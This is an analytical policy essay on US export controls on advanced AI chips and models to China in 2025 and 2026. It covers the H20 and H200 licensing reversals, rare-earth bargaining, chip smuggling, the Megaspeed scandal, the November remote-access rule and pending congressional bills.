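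Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later the company said the government had assured it of licences. Officials gave inconsistent accounts of the reason. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the decision to Chinese supplies of rare-earth magnets. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had told the Senate a few weeks earlier that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". Rhodium Group notes that officials had not previously described the April ban as a bargaining chip.

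In August Trump announced that Nvidia and its American rival AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act forbids fees for processing licence applications. By the end of the month BIS had approved H20 licences for some Chinese customers but had not issued a regulation requiring the 15 per cent payment. Nvidia's finance chief said the company might therefore ship some chips without paying it.

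Nvidia now needed licences to sell the H20, which it had sold freely before April, so the rules were still formally tighter than they had been. An administration official made this point to The Wire China in defence of the policy. However, a licence requirement restricts little if the government has promised to grant the licences.

### The GAIN AI Act and the H200

Some members of Congress tried to take part of the decision away from the executive. The GAIN AI Act, which Amazon and Microsoft reportedly supported, would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under an arms embargo. The Senate included it in its version of the yearly defence law in October 2025, but Nvidia and the White House opposed it, and negotiators from the two chambers left it out of the final text in early December. As in earlier cases,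 exporters found it easier to stop a statutory restriction from passing than to get one repealed.

On 8 December Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's processing performance, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. BIS put the policy into effect with a rule of 15 January 2026, according to JD Supra. The administration also imposed a 25 per cent import tariff on such chips, which let it collect the money without taxing exports. The chips have to pass through American customs on their way from Taiwan because the licensing rule covers only chips shipped from the United States after testing there.

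The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An applicant had to meet several conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- Sales to China would not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from American customers.
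- Total shipments to China would be no more than half of the number shipped to American customers.
- An independent American laboratory had tested samples from each shipment.
- The buyer would screen its own customers, including those who used the chips remotely.

The first condition stopped Nvidia from designing another chip just below the limits. The next two resembled the GAIN AI Act, but BIS could waive or rewrite them whenever it chose. The cap of one half was also loose. If Nvidia had sold American customers a million H200s since the chip's launch, it could send China 500,000, even if the Americans had moved on to newer chips.

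Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates a TPP of 20,800 for AMD's MI325X, 1 per cent below the performance limit. Officials evidently decided which chips they wanted to allow and then set the limits to fit them.

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the most powerful Nvidia chip available in the United States with the most powerful one that China could buy. Under the rules in force in 2025, the chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the total processing performance (TPP). Allowing the H200 cut the gap to 3.54 times, the same as under the October 2022 rule, because the H800 sold under that rule had matched the H200's processing performance. The H200 also has the fast data link that the 2022 rule was meant to withhold. But it still needed a licence, which BIS could refuse, while the H800 had not needed one.

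By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped. The approval figures come from *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which draws on licensing records that a House committee later released. If all the approved chips had been H200s, they would have come to almost 18 times the default limit that the diffusion rule had set for a middle-tier country such as Poland or India.

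### Why the chips did not ship

Nvidia needed Chinese buyers as well as American permission, and the Chinese government had begun to discourage companies from buying its chips. In 2024 China's planning agency issued energy-efficiency rules for data centres that technically excluded the H20, though companies went on installing it. On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia announced that it would resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any hidden means of access. In September the regulator reportedly told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

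According to its accounts, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, most of them before the ban. In the quarter that ended in October, after the government had lifted the ban and issued some licences, it sold about $50 million worth.

China also resisted the H200. On the day BIS released the new rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that Sacks believed China was "rejecting" the chip. Reuters reported that week that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to let H200s into the country.

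Beijing had a good reason to refuse chips that its companies wanted. Nvidia's software, CUDA, is much easier to use than Huawei's, so most Chinese developers would choose Nvidia if they could. Every company that chose Nvidia would delay the growth of a Chinese alternative, and the American government had shown in April 2025 that it could cut off supplies suddenly. Beijing may also have hoped that Washington would offer something better if it refused the H200.

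In the spring of 2026 Chinese companies still lacked the chips they wanted, but for orders Washington had approved, the immediate obstacle was Chinese policy. Shipment counts alone would therefore overstate how firmly the American restriction was holding, because much of the decision had passed to Beijing. American export licences usually last four years, so unless BIS revoked them, China could let in several hundred thousand chips without any further decision in Washington.

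### The Affiliates Rule and rare earths

The Affiliates Rule was a simpler exchange. Before it, a company on the Entity List could set up a subsidiary under another name, and American exporters could sell to the subsidiary without the licence they needed to sell to the parent. The rule, issued in September 2025, extended the licence requirement to companies at least half owned by firms on the list. It added those firms' holdings together, so it also covered a company in which two of them each held 30 per cent. Exporters therefore had to investigate who owned their customers.

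Rhodium Group had listed the rule in July 2025 among several measures that BIS was preparing to contain China's chip industry, so BIS had not invented it for use in negotiations. But the rule took effect during a trade truce, and China treated it as a breach. On 9 October China announced much wider controls on rare earths, which would have required Chinese licences even for some foreign products containing tiny amounts of them. The next day Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff.

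Trump and Xi Jinping settled the dispute in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended its October controls for a year, and in return the United States suspended its new Affiliates Rule for the same period. China's licensing requirements for seven rare earths, introduced in April, stayed in force, so China kept much of the leverage it had held before.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has stayed the rule until 10 January 2027 but has not repealed it, so it returns if officials do nothing. This makes it easier for the United States to threaten to restore the rule if China breaks the bargain. It also gives China a reason to renew its own threat before each deadline.

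The administration had made a similar exchange earlier in 2025. In May it restricted sales of chip-design software in retaliation for China's limits on rare earths, and in July it lifted the restriction after China agreed to resume some exports. Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement under Biden, told The Wire China that the United States had always denied using export controls for economic leverage. If allies stop believing this, they have less reason to accept losses for a common restriction, since Washington might trade it away.

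### A licence requirement for AI models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves. It required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals in the United States, apparently because the models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, write that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The department authorised release to specific trusted partners the same month, according to a briefing they cite by the law firm Mayer Brown. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, so this restriction took effect far more quickly and completely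 than one on chips, which people can resell. It also imposed losses on American customers, which gave them an immediate reason to want it relaxed.

Foreign substitutes for the American models were improving but still weaker. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a model it planned to let anyone download. British and American government testers found that it broke through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded in six or seven. A licence requirement could therefore still deny foreign users something valuable, but how long it could do so depended on the next Chinese release.

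### Arguments for and against selling chips

Rhodium Group calls the Biden policy "freeze-in-place" because it kept the performance limit fixed as chips improved. Such a limit becomes stricter each year. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a limit set at the speed of the best chip would equal a quarter of the best chip's speed in just under three years, and about an eleventh in five. The alternative is a "sliding scale", under which the United States would allow better chips as Huawei and other Chinese makers caught up. American officials used a similar approach for computers in the 1990s.

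Supporters of chip sales argue that a fixed limit gives Huawei the Chinese market as soon as its chips pass that level. Huawei could use the income to improve its products and then compete with Nvidia abroad. If Chinese developers keep writing programs for Nvidia's software, they will find it harder to switch to another company's chips. Lutnick said the aim was to get them "addicted" to American technology. Sales to China also help pay for Nvidia's research.

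Opponents reply that China's main problem is a shortage of chips, and that American sales relieve it. The disagreement depends partly on how many Chinese chips the American ones would replace. If s is the share of American sales that displace Chinese chips of equal power, then

computing power added in China = power of the American chips sold × (1 − s)

If Huawei can make as many chips as Chinese companies want, s may be close to 1, and American sales take customers from Huawei while adding little to China's total. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, s is close to 0, and nearly every American chip adds to the total.

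The evidence from 2025 suggests that China's capacity to make advanced AI chips was low. Lutnick told members of Congress in June that China could make only about 200,000 that year. Other estimates reached 700,000 or more, partly because Huawei had obtained components from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC through other Chinese companies. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 per cent in 2027. Sacks, however, criticised the Biden administration for assuming that China could not make enough chips to export. He and Lutnick, both senior officials in the Trump administration, defended the same sales but disagreed about the most important fact, China's production capacity.

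A low value of s weakens the short-run case for sales, but the longer-term case could still be right, because software habits could hold Huawei back even while it sells everything it makes. Rhodium Group doubts that these habits would hold it back. Huawei is developing software to run programs written for Nvidia's chips, and Chinese companies have learned since 2022 not to rely on American supplies. A sliding scale could also encourage the Chinese government to support Huawei, because each improvement in Chinese chips would give the United States a reason to allow better American ones.

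The Chinese government's response created a problem for both sides of this argument. It kept out the H20 and H200, as if it agreed with Lutnick that American sales would slow Chinese chipmakers. But selling chips to keep China dependent cannot succeed if China can refuse to buy them, and the government seemed willing to accept a shortage of computing power to avoid dependence.

People also disagree about what the controls are for. The 2022 rule emphasised nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and surveillance. Dean Ball, who helped to write Trump's AI Action Plan before leaving the administration, told The Wire China that the Chinese army would get the computing power it needed whether or not the H20 was on sale, and that the real issue was economic competition. He is probably right that a national limit cannot keep a few thousand chips from an army, but it can make training the largest models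 and running AI throughout an economy more expensive, which also has military value. An Nvidia spokesperson compared the risk from chip sales to that from commercial jetliners and pickup trucks. The comparison would be more convincing for the H20 than for a chip that can train advanced models.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any performance gap will last, noting that Britain's bans on exporting textile machinery did not stop the United States and continental Europe from building rival industries. But supporters of the controls need a lead of only a few years if AI advances quickly in that time. A proposal in August 2025 to sell China a weakened version of Nvidia's B300 was harder to reconcile with keeping any lead. Saif Khan, who helped design the Biden controls, said that unlimited sales of such a chip would amount to cancelling the policy, because buyers could compensate by buying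 more.

### Why the controls loosened

Bargaining under Chinese pressure explains the Affiliates Rule and the controls on design software best. In both cases China made a matching concession at about the same time, and the United States kept the ability to restore the restriction. Bargaining also explains part of the H20 reversal, if Lutnick's account is more accurate than Bessent's. It explains the H200 decision poorly. Trump announced that decision more than five weeks after the truce, and China made no public concession for it and then kept the chips out. Trump said that Xi had responded positively, but if China had demanded the H200 in return for a concession, it would probably have let companies buy it.

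The administration's choice of which controls to loosen fits the belief that sales keep China dependent. It allowed sales of better chips but kept the controls on the machines China needs to make its own, and in August 2025 it tightened the rules on sending such machines to foreign-owned factories in China. The H200 is only slightly more powerful than Huawei's best chip of 2025, as a sliding scale would require. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release that controls should "evolve with changes in technology" and that the sales would strengthen American technology.

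Other parts of the policy do not fit this belief in dependence. A government trying to win customers from Huawei would not normally cap Nvidia's shipments or take 25 per cent of the revenue, which makes the chips more expensive or less profitable to sell. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump giving jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers as his reasons. The same administration had also banned the H20 in April 2025, so if officials believed in dependence by July, they had adopted the idea within three months.

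Huang spent those months making that argument to them. Two analysts told The Wire China that when Trump called the H20 "obsolete" in August, his words sounded like Nvidia's private talking points. The relief went to the two American companies with the most to gain, and the January limits fitted their products. The defence and intelligence agencies published no assessment explaining why a chip that had been too dangerous to sell in November was safe to sell in December. The different treatment of chips and chipmaking machines seems to favour the dependence explanation, but it also suits Nvidia, because controls on the machines hold back its main Chinese competitor.

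Lobbying is therefore the most likely main cause of the H200 decision, with the belief in dependence as the argument that made it acceptable. But Nvidia had opposed the controls since 2022, when its losses were already large, and had failed to stop them from becoming stricter under Biden. By the summer of 2025, President Trump was making such decisions himself and was willing to trade controls for money or minerals. The White House had closed the office that designed much of the Biden policy, and BIS had lost at least 30 per cent of its staff working on export policy and licences, so fewer officials were left who might have argued against the sale.

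## The controls on AI chips since October 2026: diversion, scandal and legislation

BIS also had few people to check where chips went after they left the United States. In early 2025 it had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. The Trump administration asked Congress to give the bureau $450 million for 2027, more than double its 2025 budget, but Avellar and Grunewald expect the bureau to be short of resources even with that budget (*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). In the autumn of 2026 a scandal over one of Nvidia's customers drew attention to the problem, and Congress moved to write some of the chip controls into law.

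### How many chips reached Chinese users

In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated, for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody has counted the smuggled chips and the evidence is scattered. The median is less than a sixth of the nearly 880,000 chips that the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026, so generous licensing could supply China with far more chips than smuggling did.

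Prosecutions cover only a small part of the smuggling. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. If each chip cost $30,000, the case involved about 5,300 of them, or 4 per cent of the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. On the day the pleas were announced, Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allege that the men deceived inspectors, which suggests that even site visits, the most reliable check BIS has, can fail.

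Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres. In October 2023 BIS had banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether the ban covered rentals. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Import figures do not separate chips used locally from those rented to Chinese companies or smuggled onward, so they are weak evidence of how much each contributed to the imports.

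The formula for effective denial also needs a term for units rented abroad. In the earlier invented case, buyers went without 40 of the 100 units they wanted. If they rented 15 units located abroad, effective denial would fall from 40 to 25 per cent.

### The reports about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. American authorities began investigating it in 2024 over possible export violations, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies it would not sell to. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

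On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. China's foreign ministry called the espionage claims unfounded. Jensen Huang acknowledged the relationship on 8 November and resigned four days later. As Lau and colleagues recount, Nvidia's directors reinstated him on 23 November under pressure from Vice President JD Vance and from Trump, who also decided which chips the company could sell to China.

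The newspaper also reported that Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The timing alone is weak evidence of interference, because only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges and it would normally take over a serious case. House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions. They had published no findings by early December.

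### The November rule on overseas data centres

On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on renting chips abroad, which took effect three days later. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre already has the chips and later starts to serve such a customer.

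Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, counting linked data centres together. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The limit is equivalent to about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, each with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000. That is well below the few thousand H800s, each with the same TPP as an H100, that DeepSeek reportedly used. Because BIS set the limit as a total TPP, it will cover fewer chips as each chip becomes more powerful.

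The rule leaves officials considerable discretion, because they will review applications case by case instead of presuming denial. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it judged the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. American cloud companies can therefore expand in these countries more easily than local rivals, which gives them a commercial reason to defend the rule. BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties. It also formally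 removed the AI diffusion rule, 18 months after announcing its repeal.

The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, whereas such rules usually come from Commerce. Three days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly questioned the oversight of Nvidia's customers. Commerce has a duty to promote exports and the Treasury has no comparable one, which may help explain why the rule was stricter than Commerce's recent decisions.

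BIS also claimed that its 2023 rule had already prohibited many of these rentals. Morrison Foerster calls this contestable. Many companies had thought that renting was legal, and BIS had done little to correct them. If BIS's reading stands, it could punish data centres for past rentals as well as refuse them new chips.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in a committee statement, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). But BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment, and can relax it just as quickly. BIS had suspended the Affiliates Rule about six weeks after issuing it.

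### The Entity List and Huang's testimony

On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim that any had occurred. Megaspeed says it complies with American export rules. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which called the listing a mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. BIS had last added companies to the list in October 2025, the month of the trade truce with China.

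The listing may have changed little in practice. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council, said BIS had failed to apply its rule on foreign-made products to the company. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so he concluded that the listing had "ZERO effect". He probably overstated this. The rule of 16 November already required a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and BIS's separate rule on foreign-made AI chips still applied worldwide. McGuire's criticism applies more clearly to foreign-made goods that no other rule covers.

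Huang answered questions from members of the House in private on 1 December. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who was there, said Huang accepted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Two days later Huang testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting or would divert them, and that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China".

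His belief matters legally because, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does with their chips unless they had "knowledge" that it intended to divert them. Under BIS guidance, however, a company that sees warning signs must ask questions and cannot deliberately avoid finding out. Nvidia could therefore have obeyed the law even though Huang admitted that chips reached China, but investigators will want to know what warnings its staff saw before June 2025.

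At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying repeatedly to justify selling chips to China. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its relevant records (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those records would be better evidence of what the company knew than anything Huang or his critics said that day.

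### What the three bills would do

By then, leaders of both parties wanted to attach three export control bills to the annual defence law. The table describes the bills as of early December 2026.

| Bill | Main requirement | What the executive would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No sales to China and other "countries of concern" of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line, and limits on Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips | Whether to license weaker chips such as the H200 |
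| Chip Security Act | A way to track the location or check the inventory of advanced chips sent abroad | Which method to require, and how closely to check the results |
| MATCH Act | Tighter limits on chipmaking tools from allied countries, by agreement or by extending American rules to foreign firms | How to negotiate with allies, and whether to let firms service restricted tools already in China |

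Reports disagree about how long the AI OVERWATCH ban would last. On 1 December Lau and colleagues described an updated version that would ban the sales permanently, but on 4 December Eastland reported that the bill would block them for at least 18 months. Negotiators may have changed the draft in between, or the ban may have no end date but let officials relax it after 18 months. Negotiators had not published the final text.

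If Trump signed the law in late December 2026, an 18-month ban would end in late June 2028, nearly seven months before his term does, and he could then decide whether to allow the sales. If chips kept improving at the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, Nvidia's best chip would by then be about twice as fast as its best chip when the ban began, so the company could argue that Blackwell chips were no longer advanced.

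Either version would ban sales that Trump has repeatedly said he opposes. Blackwell chips are one generation newer than the H200, which he did allow, and Nvidia now sells a still newer line, Vera Rubin. The ban would keep him and his successors from allowing those sales later, but it would not reverse the decision on the H200. Nvidia says it has halted H200 shipments to China, and the reported ban would not prevent it from resuming them under its licences.

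For chips that stay legal to sell with a licence, the bill as introduced in the House would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Congress could then block a licence by enacting a joint resolution. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, modelled the procedure on the review of large arms sales.

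Such a resolution is hard to enact because the president can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January 2027, so they would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a Republican president. Congress has never blocked an arms sale by this method. The notices might still restrain officials, because committees would learn who the buyers were before the chips left. House members released records of the H200 approvals more than six months after officials had granted them.

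The Chip Security Act depends on technology that Nvidia and other companies had called untested and possibly infeasible. Avellar and Grunewald describe a method that times how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, which sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

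A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China. A slower reply is less informative, because a busy network can also cause delay. The method also reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It cannot detect a forbidden customer who rents a chip that is where the exporter said it would be, so tracking has to be combined with the rules on remote access.

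On 30 November, three days before Huang's hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The announcement showed that some tracking was feasible, and it may also have helped Nvidia influence which method Commerce would require.

Toolmakers won the clearest concession. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the later version would allow it with American permission. If officials approved everything, the change could be worth more than €4 billion a year, based on the ASML finance chief's estimate of what a servicing ban would cost. The bill would still apply American rules to foreign firms if negotiations failed, as Reagan did to European pipeline suppliers in 1982. ASML would find it harder to defy those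 rules than the pipeline suppliers did, because it makes essential light sources in California.

### The defence bill on 4 December

Nvidia and the White House, which had kept the GAIN AI Act out of the defence law in late 2025, also resisted AI OVERWATCH at first. In January 2026 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post accusing the bill's sponsors of trying to limit the president's authority, and Mast dismissed criticism of it as Nvidia's "lobbying talking points", according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Mast's committee approved the bill that month by 42 votes to 2.

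The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the White House was helping to write the legislation. It had added language on Chinese access to chips through overseas data centres, and officials had given technical advice on the MATCH Act without endorsing it. Accounts differ on how far the bills had advanced. The Korea Times reported on 11 November that the Senate's defence bill already contained all three bills, while Kasanmascheff still described the chip ban as a proposed Senate amendment on 23 November.

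Scott, the last person whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December to include the bills in the defence bill, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Eastland's account relies on unnamed people who described private negotiations. As of 4 December 2026, the final defence bill had not been published and neither chamber had voted on it. The White House could still seek changes before the negotiators finished. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and it overrode Trump's veto of one in January 2021.

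This attempt got further than the one in 2025 partly because a new scandal made it embarrassing to take Nvidia's side. Evidence that chips were leaking cannot fully explain the difference, since investigators had suspected Megaspeed since 2024 and Congress had heard about smuggling for years. The November elections also gave Republican leaders a reason to act, because Democrats would control both chambers from January and could then write a stricter law, as The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* points out. Satellites returned to the munitions list in 1998 in a similar way, after a scandal gave Congress support that the security argument alone had not provided.

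Huang changed his public position too. He had called the GAIN AI Act "detrimental" to the United States, but in December he told the Senate that Americans should have the most advanced chips first. Senator Jim Banks, who had sponsored the act, reminded him that Nvidia had hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Huang said he did not recall calling the act detrimental.

### The Huawei objection

Huang still argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market and a chance to set standards for the rest of the world. His supporters add that smuggling cases show only that chips get past the controls, and that they might get past stricter ones too. Supporters of the bills reply that the controls have slowed China's progress in AI chips, and that the resulting gap is worth defending even if enforcement is imperfect.

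The objection has become weaker for direct sales, because China's own government has been protecting Huawei's market by keeping out the H20 and H200. An American ban on Blackwell sales will protect Huawei further only if Beijing would otherwise have let those chips in. It might have, since they are much better than anything Huawei makes.

The argument is stronger against the limits on remote access. Chinese developers who rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia keep writing programs for Nvidia's software, as supporters of chip sales wanted, and the United States can cut off their access more easily than if the chips were in Shenzhen. If developers lose that access, some will turn to Huawei. But renting also gave them computing power that Huawei could not supply, and as long as Huawei sells every advanced chip it can make, extra customers will do little to increase its output. The rental limits would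 therefore hurt Chinese developers first and could help Huawei later, once it can make enough chips to serve the customers Nvidia has lost.

### Would a statute last?

If the ban becomes law, Nvidia will need a new act of Congress to repeal it, whereas it won relief for the H200 by persuading one president. Democrats will also be able to issue subpoenas from January, so officials who weaken the controls can expect public questions. The ban on selling Blackwell chips should be fairly easy to enforce at the source, because very few companies make such chips and all would risk heavy penalties.

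But the executive already had strong powers before any of these bills and used them slowly. BIS could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List at any time after the investigation began in 2024, and no new statute would have forced it to. The Business Times argues that laws "the executive implements reluctantly tend to bend", and notes that both parties think BIS has too few experts. Trump has also stood by Huang, whom he calls a genius, and the White House has publicly backed Lutnick.

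How long the chip ban lasts will depend largely on whether the final text lets the president waive it. If it includes a clause like the one Trump used to set aside the Graham Act's main sanctions, the ban would last only as long as the president supported it. Otherwise, a president who wanted to allow sales would have to stretch the definition of a covered chip or decline to enforce the law, and Nvidia might hesitate to make large sales that a later administration could prosecute.

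The other provisions depend more on BIS. A tracking requirement will do little if the bureau has nobody to investigate a chip that turns up in the wrong country, and a limit on remote access requires officials to find out who a data centre's customers are. The provision on servicing chipmaking tools would be the easiest to undermine, because officials could approve every application without changing the law and, since American licensing is secret, without telling the public.
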